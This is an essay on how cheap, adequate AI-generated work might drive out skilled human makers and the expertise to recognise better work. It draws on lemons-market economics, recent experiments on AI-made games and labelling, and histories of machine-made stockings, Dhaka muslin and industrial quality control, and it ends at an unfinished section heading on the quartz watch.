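# Cheap, adequate AI output and the loss of the expertise to recognise better work

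## The claim and how a market can choose worse work

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, translations and software, usually for a small fraction of what a person charges. Their work may be adequate output, meaning work that meets a buyer's need but that a skilled judge would rank below the best available. Buyers who can get adequate work for almost nothing may stop paying for better work. The people who made the better work may then find other jobs, and the ability to tell good work from adequate work may be lost when they leave. People judge new work against a quality baseline, the standard of past or present work that they know, and those who have seen only adequate work have nothing better to compare it with. The same worry applies to factory cloth and cheap watches, and among current trades to translation and stock photography.

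Stated in full, the claim is a chain of five links:

1. The cheap product is worse in some respect.
2. Buyers choose it anyway.
3. Skilled makers leave the trade and train no successors.
4. The ability to recognise better work goes with them.
5. Later judges take the lower standard as normal.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The cheap product may turn out to be as good or better. Buyers may refuse it. Makers may continue in a smaller trade and keep teaching. Collectors, critics and inspectors who never made the thing themselves may still recognise better work. Later judges may know from surviving examples that older work was better. If each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance. Showing that a trade lost its makers to a machine therefore does not prove the claim. The other four links must also be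 checked in every case, from the knitting frame to machine translation.

### Two routes to the cheaper product

Buyers can end up with worse work knowingly or unknowingly, and an example with invented figures shows how much the two cases differ. A human-made leaflet costs 100 to produce and is worth 140 to the buyer, while a machine-made one costs 5 to produce. Competition keeps each price close to cost.

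Suppose first that the machine's leaflet is worth 60. The buyer gains 40 by hiring the human (140 less 100) and 55 by using the machine (60 less 5). Even a buyer who sees every flaw in the machine's leaflet will switch, because it is worth 80 less but costs 95 less. Switching leaves the buyer better off whenever the machine's leaflet is worth more than 45.

Low prices also bring in buyers who never hired anyone. *Why Slop Matters* (2026), a qualified defence of mass-produced AI content, starts from the point that people want a great deal of specialised material whose audience is too small to cover the cost of making it. A club secretary who values a human-made leaflet at 70 will not pay 100 for it but may well pay 5 for a worse one, and no human maker loses a sale. So a large increase in cheap work is not in itself evidence of crowd-out, the fall in human-made production that the entry of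 AI-made goods causes.

Now suppose the machine's leaflet is worth only 20. An informed buyer still chooses the human's, because 40 is more than 15. But the difference may be hidden quality, which a buyer cannot see when choosing and sometimes cannot see afterwards. Let *s* be the share of offers that are human-made. A leaflet of unknown origin is worth on average 140*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 20 + 120*s*, and a sensible buyer will pay no more than that. Human makers need at least 100, which they can get only while *s* is two thirds or more. At a share of 0.8 the buyer's limit is 116 and the human makers stay in business, but at 0.6 the limit is 92 and they stop.

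Keeping *s* at two-thirds or above is hard. A machine seller who charged 10 would reveal that the work was machine-made, since no human could work at that price. Machine sellers therefore charge what humans charge and make at least 95 on every sale. Profits that large attract more machine sellers, and *s* falls. Once the humans have left, the buyer gains at most 15 on a job that could have yielded 40.

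The theory behind this outcome comes from Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, an article on used cars named after the American slang for a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, called it probably the most important single contribution to the literature on the economics of information. In Akerlof's example, the quality *x* of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than *p* offer them for sale, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. Buyers cannot judge individual cars, and the average one is worth only 0.75*p* to them, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would still be worth only 1.5 to buyers.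 No car sells. Economists call this process adverse selection, in which better sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell their goods from worse ones.

Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, the old rule that bad money drives out good, but noted a difference. People who spend debased coins and hoard sound ones can presumably tell them apart, whereas buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad. The distinction matters for machine-made work too. Human makers lose business to machine sellers whether or not buyers can recognise the better work, so sales figures don't distinguish the two cases. Telling buyers who made the leaflet changes nothing for those who could already judge the work, but it leads the others to hire the human again.

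### The remedies, and who has to operate them

Most markets in which buyers can't easily judge quality have not collapsed. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences among the institutions that sustain them. Later economists worked out when such remedies work.

Reputation is the cheapest. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, asked what price keeps a seller honest when buyers learn the quality only after paying. In the leaflet trade, a seller known for human work could deliver machine work for one round, pocket the price less 5, and shut up shop. The honest seller earns the price less 100, but earns it every round. With *r* as the interest rate per round, *c*(*q*) the cost of good work and *c*(*q*₀) the cost of the worst work on sale, honesty pays only if

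*p*(*q*) ≥ *c*(*q*) + *r*[*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀)].

With one job a year and interest at 5 per cent, the price has to be 104.75. The extra 4.75 gives the seller a reason to be honest, and it is a small amount for a buyer with 40 to gain.

The premium grows when buyers are slow to discover the true quality. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the article, covers this delay and faults that buyers may never detect. If the truth about a leaflet takes five years to emerge, the price needed to keep sellers honest rises to about 126. Above 125, buyers do better with openly machine-made work, so reputation no longer keeps the better work on sale. If buyers notice the true quality only one time in ten, the price has to reach 147.50, more than the leaflet is worth. Reputation therefore protects good restaurants better than, say, good translations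 of contracts, where a wrong clause may go unread until a dispute.

Warranties move the risk to the seller, but only until they expire. Shapiro left them out of the model for that reason, giving the example of a washing machine that should last ten years but has a one-year guarantee. Warranties also require a fault that both sides can agree on, such as a breakdown, and a dull illustration has no such fault.

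Labels can show buyers differences in quality that they would otherwise miss. If good sellers can prove their quality at little cost, they will, and buyers will assume that sellers who stay silent are worse. In practice, sellers choose what to reveal. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested a label that was true but incomplete. Its 330 participants faced thirty decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews, and could delegate each one to any of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15 per cent. For some participants, an accuracy label exposed two out of every three lemons. When three of the ten systems were lemons, people with the label avoided them about as well as possible. When nine were lemons, they still picked them 55 percentage points more often than necessary. This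 suggests that a partial label helps most while good sellers are still common, which is before anyone is likely to see a need for it.

The same experiment suggests that we should not assume buyers choose purely by calculation. Where the labels exposed every lemon, participants could always pick a system that was right nine times in ten, yet they delegated only 57.7 per cent of the decisions. Some people prefer to have a human do a task, in this case themselves, even when they could expect better results from delegating it.

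Minimum standards are the bluntest remedy. Banning the leaflet worth 20 protects a buyer who cannot judge quality, but banning the leaflet worth 60 costs an informed buyer 15 and leaves the club secretary with nothing. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, showed that declining quality is a general feature of markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that minimum standards help in a number of cases but are not ideal. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed about the decline in quality but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having, so a lemons problem alone does not justify one.

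All these remedies need somebody who can tell good work from bad. Reputation works only if customers eventually notice bad work, and a warranty pays out only if an arbitrator recognises the defect. Certifiers and inspectors need the skill from the start. Akerlof thought identifying quality was the important skill of the merchant, who could profit by as much as the gap between what sellers would accept and what buyers would pay. That is a reason for optimism, since it means a market will pay for judgement. But the fourth link in the chain is the serious one, because losing the ability to recognise better work would also remove the means of repairing the market.

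### A model and an experiment from 2026

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) applies Akerlof's reasoning to AI content. "Human temporal learning" is Cao's term for knowledge that builds up through years of engagement with a problem. Work based on such knowledge has value *q*_H and cost *c*_H, while work that relies mainly on AI has a lower value, *q*_L. The share of the first kind in the pool is λ. When nobody checks where work comes from, the reward for each piece is λ*q*_H + (1 − λ)*q*_L. If that falls below *c*_H, the people who put in the years drop out. This lowers λ and therefore the reward, so those with slightly lower costs drop out next. The leaflet example is this model with values of 140 and 20 and a cost of 100.

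Cao adds the decision to check. An editor, a customer or a court can pay *c*_v to inspect a piece, and inspection tells the two kinds apart with reliability *g*, from 0 (useless) to 1 (certain). Inspecting is worthwhile roughly when *g* times the gap in value exceeds *c*_v. In the leaflet trade the gap is 120, so an inspection with *g* at one half is worth up to 60. If polished machine output pushes *g* down to one tenth, inspection is worth only 12, and few experts will read a piece closely for that. Cao concludes that AI that formats correctly and avoids obvious errors is better AI, but also makes careful human work harder to pick out.

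Cao sorts real fields by how much checking has declined. Doctors still review AI-written discharge summaries because mistakes hurt patients, and lawyers check citations because courts punish false ones. Checking has declined further in academic reviewing. Of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, at least 50 contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers still had the expertise to check references, but the volume of work left them too little time to do it.

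The argument's weak point is its first step, the assumption that human work is better than AI work (*q*_H > *q*_L). Because the model assumes this, its results can't support it. Cao concedes that, for goods people simply consume, displacing the costlier human producers may be efficient if AI work is just as good. Cao also allows that subsidies, licences, reputation or love of the work may keep some skilled people working when the model predicts they would leave.

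Different assumptions change who leaves the market. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) let buyers see quality and limit the quality AI can reach. AI takes the low-priced end of the market, the best human makers survive at high prices, and those in the middle leave. That would matter for the third link if future masters usually pass through the middle. The survival of the best makers is not much of a finding, though, because Zhang and Zhang tuned their simulation so that some human creators would survive and some would not, and the limit on AI quality is itself an assumption.

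Experiments can test whether cheap AI work is worse and whether buyers would reject it if they knew its source. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for computer games. In their first study, 296 people each improved plain black-and-white games, similar to Tetris or Pong, by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, a language model wrote a single instruction to the same agent and could not test the result. Participants then tried one another's games and the AI's, and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new version for a minute instead of the plain one. Anyone whose maximum was above a randomly drawn price paid that price, so participants had no reason to misstate their maximum.

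Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. The researchers then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and tested their games on a new group of 549 buyers. Buyers again offered more for the AI's games, but by a smaller margin. They rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Both groups of makers had expected their own games to get higher offers than the AI's, the professionals by 17 cents.

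Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when they did not know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference chance could easily explain. Buyers who were not told could not guess the designer. They gave the AI's games a 59.3 per cent chance of being human-designed and the humans' games 58.2 per cent. Buyers who were told remembered the designer correctly for nearly 93 per cent of games, so they had not overlooked the label.

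For this product, the first step in the chain fails, at least in the opinion of the buyers. Two features of the experiment limit how widely that result applies. Buyers tried each game before naming a price, so they could see most of what mattered to them, and the experiment provides little evidence about goods whose faults appear later. The judges were also ordinary players who spent about a minute on each game. Adequate output is by definition work that satisfies a buyer but not a skilled judge, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask skilled judges. They expect the result to apply to mid-level creative jobs, but are less sure about markets with superstars, such as music and books.

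Earlier experiments on labels mostly found the opposite. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, summarises several of them. In one set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. In another, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the caption named an AI as the maker. Those participants only gave ratings, while Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers spent their own bonus money, and people may well give AI work a lower rating in a questionnaire but still be happy to buy it. The goods also differed, so comparing the studies cannot show whether spending money explains the different results. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-made pictures, found that without labels people tend to attribute the works they like to humans, regardless of who or what made them, but its data include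 no purchases.

The case for compulsory labels depends on this disagreement. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires creators to declare their use of AI. It finds that the rule is best for the platform only when AI's value and its cost advantage are both moderate. But the model assumes that viewers value work less when it carries the label. If viewers behave like the game buyers, the label loses most of its effect, good or bad.

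### What the price leaves out

The sums so far cover only buyers and sellers, but paid work also trains people. Much of what a skilled worker knows is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and never fully write down. They usually acquire it by working beside somebody who already has it. Some of those who learn become evaluators, whose judgement settles how good a piece of work or an AI system is. Evaluators such as editors, examiners and expert witnesses serve many people who never paid for their training.

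*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents an economic model in which a novice who works beside an expert reaches the expert's level of skill one period later. Because skill raises future pay, novices accept low wages to work with the best experts, in effect paying for part of their training. This arrangement ends when automation lets the expert work without a novice. It is hard to replace with a teaching contract because the knowledge is tacit, so nobody can verify how much of it an expert has passed on.

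A novice accepts a low wage for the sake of higher earnings later, not for the benefit that strangers will get from the novice's judgement. Employers also leave out the benefit to others when they decide whether to train juniors. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms which cut junior posts save money now but shrink the later supply of experienced staff, though it acknowledges that the hiring figures it uses do not isolate junior software jobs. A firm that keeps training juniors bears the whole cost and may lose them to a rival that trained none. Cao lists a shrinking pool of evaluators among the burdens on later researchers and users, and points out that as the pool shrinks, each inspection becomes more expensive, even in fields where checking still works today.

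In the leaflet example, the total gain is 15 when the informed buyer switches to machine work worth 60. If each human commission also gives the maker or the maker's apprentice practice worth more than 15 to outsiders, the switch is a loss overall, even though the buyer calculated correctly and nobody hid anything. When quality is hidden, the market already loses 25 per leaflet, and the lost practice adds to that loss. No single buyer has a reason to count the lost practice, because one commission makes no visible difference to the number of people who can judge quality, and a buyer who pays extra to keep a craft alive shares the benefit with everyone who did not.

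Nobody can work out from the theory how large the uncounted benefit is, and there are reasons to think it is sometimes small. A trade that trains a thousand people a year may need only fifty evaluators, in which case it can lose half the work and still have all the evaluators it needs. People might also learn to judge work without learning to make it, or they might learn from the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann let some of their makers watch the AI design a game, and the games those people made afterwards scored higher for fun, creativity and polish, though buyers did not offer significantly more for them. The makers also took slightly less pride in the results, which may make them less likely to stay in the trade.

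### Shifting baselines

The best-known model of the last link comes from marine biology. In his one-page 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the size and mix of fish stocks at the start of its own careers as its baseline, and measures later change from there. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have declined further, and these smaller stocks become the new baseline. Each generation therefore records only the modest loss during its own careers, and nobody records the total. Recovery targets end up too low because they aim for stocks that earlier scientists would have called depleted.

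Pauly's remedy was to treat old testimony as data. One anecdote came from a colleague whose grandfather, fishing for mackerel in the Kattegat in the 1920s, complained about the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his nets. Pauly noted that astronomers use observations thousands of years old, while fisheries scientists had no settled way to use such reports.

The comparison with skilled work only partly holds, because fish can be counted. A biologist with good enough records can show that a stock fell, whatever people thought at the time. The quality of a translation or a drawing is largely a matter of judgement by people who know the craft, and their judgement is what is in doubt. A decline in complaints could mean that the work has improved or that customers expect less of it. Older practitioners' belief that standards are slipping is also weak evidence, since they may be right or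 may be attached to the way they learned to work.

Better evidence would come from having judges of different generations mark the same work. A new panel could mark examination pieces, prize entries or sample translations that another panel marked thirty years ago, with the dates, makers' names and old marks removed. The new judges should have about as many years of practice as the old ones had, or a difference in experience will look like a difference between generations. It would help to mark countable faults, such as a wrong figure or an omitted sentence, separately from style, because fashions in style change without anyone losing skill.

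The change in marks would show whether the judges' standards had fallen or they had lost the ability to recognise better work. If the new panel ranks the pieces in the same order as the old one but passes work that used to fail, its members can still see the difference but have come to expect less, which is Pauly's drift. If the new panel can no longer rank the pieces and misses countable faults that the old panel caught, its members have lost the ability to tell better work from worse.

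## 1780 to 1900: cloth and stockings made by machine

### Checking quality before the factory

Buyers relied on other people's judgement long before there were factories, and precious metal is the simplest case. The London Assay Office explains in *The Case for Hallmarking* that nobody can tell how much gold or silver an object contains by touch, feel or colour. A goldsmith who mixed in extra copper could have charged the full price for less silver, and honest rivals could have been driven out of the market through adverse selection.

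A statute of 1300 dealt with this by forbidding silver vessels to leave the workshop without the mark of a leopard's head. The guild's senior members went from shop to shop to test the metal's purity and struck the mark on silver that was 92.5 per cent pure, according to the Goldsmiths' Company's *History of the Company*. From 1363 each piece also had to carry a mark identifying its maker. According to the London Assay Office, a law of 1478 made the Company liable for penalties if its tester misbehaved.

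The buyer only had to recognise the leopard's head hallmark to know the metal was pure enough. British law still requires hallmarks, more than seven hundred years after the arrangement began. But purity is a single number that an assayer can measure without any judgement of taste, and the hallmark did not show whether a jug poured well.

Guild inspectors had to give a single verdict on cloth, even though its weave, width, dye, wear and other qualities all mattered. The University of Cambridge's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* describes a pass-fail system in which nobody could legally sell wares that failed. Customers who would gladly have bought flawed cloth at a lower price could not lawfully do so. The inspectors also had interests of their own. *Information asymmetries and craft guilds in pre-modern markets*, which draws on a large set of quality disputes from early modern Italy,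 finds that guild enforcement of quality rules was generally harmful because established groups could use the rules against competitors. It also finds that a high-quality urban textile industry controlled quality well through private checks before and after sale, backed by fair penalties.

From the 1660s, the English framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated machines, had a charter that let their company search workshops and destroy bad work. The MP Joseph Hume said in a speech on 21 July 1812 that these powers soon fell into disuse (*Commons Chamber*, in Hansard's record of parliamentary debates). When some members of the company tried to use them again in 1753, the Commons declared the charter's provisions harmful to the trade. Hume was arguing against new rules, so he had reason to stress the failure of the old ones.

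### Cut-up stockings

The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old when the knitters asked Parliament to protect their craft. William Lee invented it around 1590, and Knitting Together, a history of the East Midlands hosiery industry, says the first version made about 600 loops a minute, compared with a hand knitter's 100. The knitters were therefore defending a standard that an earlier machine had set.

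On a narrow frame, a knitter shaped the stocking while making it, moving the outer loops inwards to narrow the fabric towards the ankle. These stockings, known as fully-fashioned, had whole edges and needed only a slim seam. Wide frames, which Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* dates to 1776, produced a broad sheet. Workers cut leg shapes from it and sewed them up into stockings known as cut-ups. This took less time and skill, and hosiers (the merchants who supplied the yarn and sold the stockings) paid less for the work.

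The stockings came apart because they were cut from knitted fabric. Each row of knitting is a single thread bent into loops, and each loop secures the one below. Cutting the fabric severs that thread at the end of every row, and the loops along the cut slip free unless somebody oversews the edge carefully. The seam also had to be bulkier, since it had to stop the fabric fraying as well as join it. Bunting (1995), in an article on Derbyshire stocking-makers, adds that workers soaked the cut fabric and stretched it to shape on a leg-board. The stockings did not wear well and lost their shape in the wash.

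In March 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire demanded higher wages and an end to cut-ups. When talks failed, some of them began smashing frames. They became known as Luddites, and by some point in 1812 they had destroyed more than eight hundred frames. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Other knitters petitioned, and a select committee heard their evidence that May.

The clearest complaint about hidden defects concerned lace, which knitters also made on frames. *Parliamentary Select Committee on the Framework-knitters Petition commences* (Luddite Bicentenary, 2012) summarises the evidence of Thomas Large, a silk stocking-maker, about "single-press" lace. Large told the committee that its makers looped it once instead of twice and that it lost its shape after washing, yet some manufacturers sold it as the best kind and made huge profits. John Blackner, a knitter for 32 years,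 wanted Parliament to ban cut-up stockings. *John Blackner & Edward Allen speak at the Select Committee* (Luddite Bicentenary, 2012) reports his statement that the number of working frames in one branch of the trade had fallen from 500 in 1795 to "one or two".

Bad goods may not have caused that fall. Large also blamed wartime blockades, and demand for men's hosiery had collapsed during the Napoleonic Wars. The hosiers who gave evidence also had a stake in the matter. John Coltman of Leicester came close to denying that cut-ups existed, then told the committee that if rivals could sell such stockings abroad at three shillings a pair, British hosiers could not compete without something equally cheap. Luddite Bicentenary (2012) treats this remark as the most revealing line of the testimony.

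After hearing the hosiers, the committee changed its mind and recommended dropping the clauses on hosiery, keeping the rules for lace, and letting the whole Act expire early in 1815 unless Parliament renewed it, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012). The bill the Commons passed on 21 July contained nothing about cut-up stockings. Three days later the House of Lords postponed it for three months, which killed it. The Earl of Lauderdale compared the bill to banning worsted stockings on the assumption that everyone would then wear silk, in the debate reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012).

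Hume's speech in the Commons distinguished knowingly buying inferior goods from being deceived into buying them more clearly than anyone else in the dispute did. His example of the first was Turkey, where he said well-off people bought new clothes every year whether or not the old ones had worn out. They preferred a flimsy French cloth that was a third cheaper than the English and looked as good for one year. An English buyer, who expected longer wear, would rather have one suit of English cloth than two of French. When sellers dressed up an inferior article to look like the best, Hume wanted the law to require distinguishing marks. An earlier Act had required such marks on cotton yarn after sellers passed off an English two-thread yarn as a four-thread yarn from India.

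On this evidence, buyers of cut-up stockings mostly knew they were choosing worse work. The stockings sold at a lower price, whereas a seller hiding a fault would charge the price of sound ones. Working people who had known only hand-made woollen hose could now afford ready-made stockings, and men were changing from knee-breeches to trousers, which hid the leg. Buyers could not see in the shop what washing would do to the stockings, but they would find out within weeks and could choose differently next time. Buyers of single-press lace, however, were deceived when it was sold as the best. The manufacturers had agreed in 1808–9 to stop making inferior goods, but the agreement broke down because breaking it was so profitable.

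A second attempt at a ban, in 1819, met the same objections. According to Hansard's *Frame Work Knitters Bill*, Hume told the Commons that it would put more than 3,000 people out of work, and again proposed marking the better hosiery. In the Lords, Hansard reports, the Marquis of Lansdowne argued that hosiers had introduced the cheap stocking during a slump to give knitters work.

Knitters were still blaming "spurious" hosiery for their low pay when the commissioner R. M. Muggeridge reported on the trade in 1845. Yet an estimate from 1843, quoted in the Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958), put a man's weekly earnings at 11 or 12 shillings on a wide frame and only 7 on a narrow one. Muggeridge found other causes of poverty that had little to do with the quality of stockings. There were too many knitters, and many paid rent for their frames even in weeks without work.

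Later machines shaped stockings in the same way as Lee's frame, and these fully-fashioned stockings remained the most desirable kind until nylon arrived after the Second World War. Wearers recognised them by the seam up the back of the leg, so manufacturers of cheap seamless stockings sewed a false seam into some of theirs, occasionally added false shaping marks, and charged slightly more. Few would have bothered unless buyers still knew what better stockings looked like, well over a century after cut-ups appeared.

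### Dhaka muslin

The makers of Dhaka muslin, a cotton cloth from Bengal so light that people called it woven air, did disappear. The cloth depended on a cotton plant, *phuti karpas*, which grew only along riverbanks near Dhaka and did not survive transplanting. AramcoWorld's *Our Story of Dhaka Muslin* explains that the plant's thread stayed strong when spun finer than thread from any other cotton. Spinners and weavers worked entirely by hand, and turning the plant into cloth took sixteen steps, according to Matters Journal's *Reviving an Ancient Lost Fabric*.

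Accounts of how fine the cloth was differ widely, partly because they mix two measures. Thread count is the number of threads in a square inch of cloth. Yarn count, in the usual English system, is the number of 840-yard lengths of thread that weigh one pound, so a higher number means a finer thread. At a yarn count of 300, a pound of cotton thread is more than 140 miles long. Matters Journal gives up to 1,200 threads per square inch for the best old muslin and a minimum of 250 for cloth to count as muslin, compared with perhaps 40 to 60 for clothes today. The Narayanganj Post (2025) gives about 500.

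Cheap machine-made cloth was only one of several things that destroyed the muslin trade. From the 1780s, British mills spun fine cotton by machine, and they later undersold Bengal's spinners and weavers in Bengal itself. British tariffs on Indian cloth protected those mills at home, while the East India Company, which came to rule Bengal, controlled much of the buying there. In 1819 the Company closed its trading posts in Dhaka. Shahin (2026), writing for a University of Sheffield history site, describes weavers moving west because of banditry and politics as well as falling demand. They took seeds of the muslin cotton with them, but the thread they made there was inferior, probably because of the weather. AramcoWorld blames colonial policy for the loss of the plant. We therefore cannot tell from muslin what cheap machine-made cloth would have done to the craft in an open market.

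Two projects have tried to bring it back. The private venture Bengal Muslin, begun in 2014, reports weaving cloth of up to 400 count. Smithsonian magazine's *How Modern Researchers Are Trying to Recreate a Long-Lost Fabric* shows one of its saris, woven from a hybrid thread with a thread count of 300. The Bangladeshi government started its own project in 2018 with a budget of 121 million taka, The Daily Star reports, and the project's director has since announced a count of 750. The Star's *Bangladesh strives to revive near-extinct Mughal-era muslin* (2025) calls that figure the thread count of the yarn. Yarn has no thread count, so the figure is presumably a yarn count, which is not comparable with the 300 of the sari or the 1,200 of the old cloth.

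The government's researchers had none of the original cloth or yarn when they began, according to The Business Standard's *Revival of Dhakai Muslin*. Museums in Bangladesh had none either, so the researchers travelled to India, Egypt and Britain. At the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, curators showed them hundreds of pieces that Company merchants had shipped from Dhaka. The researchers compared genetic material from old cloth with that of living cotton plants, and one plant found in the riverside town of Kapasia was a "100 percent match", according to a team member quoted by Daily Sabah. Some history books also said the plant had grown in Kapasia. Bengal Muslin describes the fibre of its own cotton as close to the original in one place, but in *Muslin Cotton* it describes the plants as identical to the old ones.

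The revivers could therefore set themselves a target more than a century after the last people able to meet it had died. Anyone with a magnifying glass can count the threads in a museum piece, and a laboratory can identify the fibre. Surviving cloth may set the target too high, since people keep their best things, but nobody can settle for a lower one without others being able to tell. Cloth does not preserve tacit knowledge, such as how to hold the thread or when to stop twisting it. For this the revivers had help from weavers near Dhaka, who still make jamdani, a coarser relative of muslin with a count of about 80. The Narayanganj Post describes one who learned to weave muslin after three months of training. If jamdani had died out too, the museum pieces would have been much harder to copy.

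### Ruskin, Morris and Veblen

Victorian critics of the machine thought it harmed workers and buyers as well as the goods themselves. John Ruskin argued in *The Stones of Venice* (1851–53) that demanding perfect finish turns workers into tools, because people who have to copy exactly cannot also invent. He saw the roughness of medieval carving as a sign that the carver had been free to think. William Morris, the designer and socialist, said in an 1877 lecture that the public insisted on cheap goods and was too ignorant to know when they were also nasty, and that manufacturers competing on price supplied them. Together, Ruskin and Morris described a decline in which work done without thought produced ugly things, and people surrounded by ugly things stopped noticing that they were ugly.

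The economist Thorstein Veblen thought these critics had mistaken expense for beauty. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (Veblen, 1899), he argued that machine-made goods usually serve their purpose better than hand-made ones. Hand-made goods rank higher because they cost more, and small irregularities prove that they were made by hand. But bungled work looks cheap, and so does perfect work once machines can produce it. Recognising the right amount of irregularity takes training, so on this view cultivated taste is partly the ability to recognise cost. Veblen adds that people with this preference sincerely find the costlier thing more beautiful.

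Veblen wrote that diners had recently come to find candlelight softer than gas or electric light, though nobody would have said so thirty years earlier, when candles were the cheapest light for the home. He also gave the example of Morris's Kelmscott Press, which produced modern books with obsolete spelling and medieval lettering. These books were harder to read and more expensive. Still, he accepted that they might be beautiful, and that people enjoy seeing skilled work for its own sake.

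Veblen's theory explains why the taste for visible handwork grew strong only after machines had made a smooth finish cheap. It also explains the false seams on stockings, which had no function and sold because they looked expensive. It does not explain the knitters' complaints of 1812 about stockings that sagged after one wash, a defect that had nothing to do with fashion. A love of irregularity also does not explain the prestige of muslin, which buyers valued for its evenness and fineness when only handwork could achieve them.

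Ruskin and Morris are most convincing about the work itself, and Morris's complaint about the public fits lace that passed for something better. They are less convincing about taste. Greysmith (1985), in a thesis on the British printed-textile industry, used surviving prints, including the huge archive of designs that manufacturers registered from 1842, to challenge the accepted view that mechanisation had lowered craftsmanship, design and public taste. A parliamentary committee was even more enthusiastic in 1806. Its *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* credited machinery with improving the quality of exports as well as making them cheaper. The committee's members were concerned with tax revenue and trade, so their praise is weaker evidence than the prints Greysmith studied.

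Veblen's argument also raises a difficulty for the idea of adequate output, which depends on what a skilled judge would rank higher. If judges have been trained to prefer signs of expense, they will rank cheap work lower even when nothing is wrong with it. One way to test for this bias is to separate faults that appear in use from differences in appearance alone. Washing the stockings would reveal the faults. To test the differences in appearance, a manufacturer could build a machine that cheaply reproduces the irregularities of handwork. If Veblen was right, connoisseurs would soon stop admiring those irregularities.

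### What happened to skill

The best American evidence on how machines affected skill comes from the 1890s, when Congress asked the Department of Labor to compare hand and machine production. The department's investigators recorded every operation needed to make the same article by hand and by machine, and published the results in 1899. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, used these records to follow individual tasks as they passed from hand to machine and to measure how much steam power raised output per worker.

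The same records show employers replacing skilled craft workers with less skilled operatives. On average, steam and water power caused only about 16 per cent of this change. The division of labour, measured by how many of the tasks in making a product the average worker did, accounted for a good deal more. Dividing the work can affect who learns to judge the product, because someone who makes a whole shoe finds out how a badly cut piece spoils it, while someone who only punches eyelets may never see this. The records cover only jobs and output, so they cannot show whether eyelet-punchers were in fact worse judges of shoes.

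Leicester's hosiery trade fits this pattern, and steam played an even smaller part in it. In the 1840s most knitters still worked frames by hand, at home or in small shops, with an average of about three frames in each place. Children wound the yarn and women sewed the seams. Apprenticeship had practically died out by 1840, long before steam-powered factories took over the trade. Ordinary stocking-making may have lost only a modest amount of skill as a result, since Bunting reckons that a beginner could master the frame within six months. Muggeridge found that pay had held up best in a few fancy branches, where the work took considerable skill and fewer people could compete for it.

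## 1900 to 2010: instruments, watches and lost production know-how

### Gauges, charts and samples

A worker who punches eyelets all day doesn't need to know about shoes if a gauge shows whether each hole is the right size. The simplest gauge for a hole is a rod with one end slightly thicker than the other. The hole is the right size if only the thin end fits, so anyone can check a part in seconds. Nineteenth-century factories used such gauges to make parts that fit together without filing, and twentieth-century factories added written specifications for properties such as weight, strength and chemical composition. Engineers decided in advance what counted as good, and inspectors only had to compare the product with the figures.

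Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the American telephone equipment maker Western Electric, drew the first control chart in 1924. It gave manufacturers a way to check the process as well as the parts. Suppose a lathe turns shafts 10 millimetres thick, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.02. Every hour the operator measures four shafts and plots their average. Averages of four vary half as much as single shafts, so Shewhart's rule of three standard deviations puts the limits at 9.97 and 10.03. A lathe running normally produces an average outside those limits only about three times in a thousand, so a point outside them probably means something has changed. If a worn tool has moved the true average to 10.02, each sample has about a 16 per cent chance of crossing the upper limit, and the operator will notice after about six samples.

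Other engineers at the telephone company worked out how few items a buyer needs to test. Nobody can test every fuse in a batch, because the test destroys the fuse. An inspector might instead test 50 and accept the batch if no more than one fails. A batch with 1 per cent bad fuses will then pass about 91 per cent of the time, and one with 10 per cent bad fuses only about 3 per cent. A buyer who doesn't know how to make fuses can therefore be fairly safe from bad ones.

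These methods cover only what someone has thought of measuring and has an instrument to measure. A control chart shows whether a process has changed, but it won't reveal that a lathe is consistently making badly designed shafts. The comfort of a handle or the balance of a drawing is hard to quantify. Somebody also has to write the specification, and that person needs the judgement that inspectors no longer require. Industry could therefore manage with fewer people who understood the whole product, but it depended more on each of them.

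### The quartz watch

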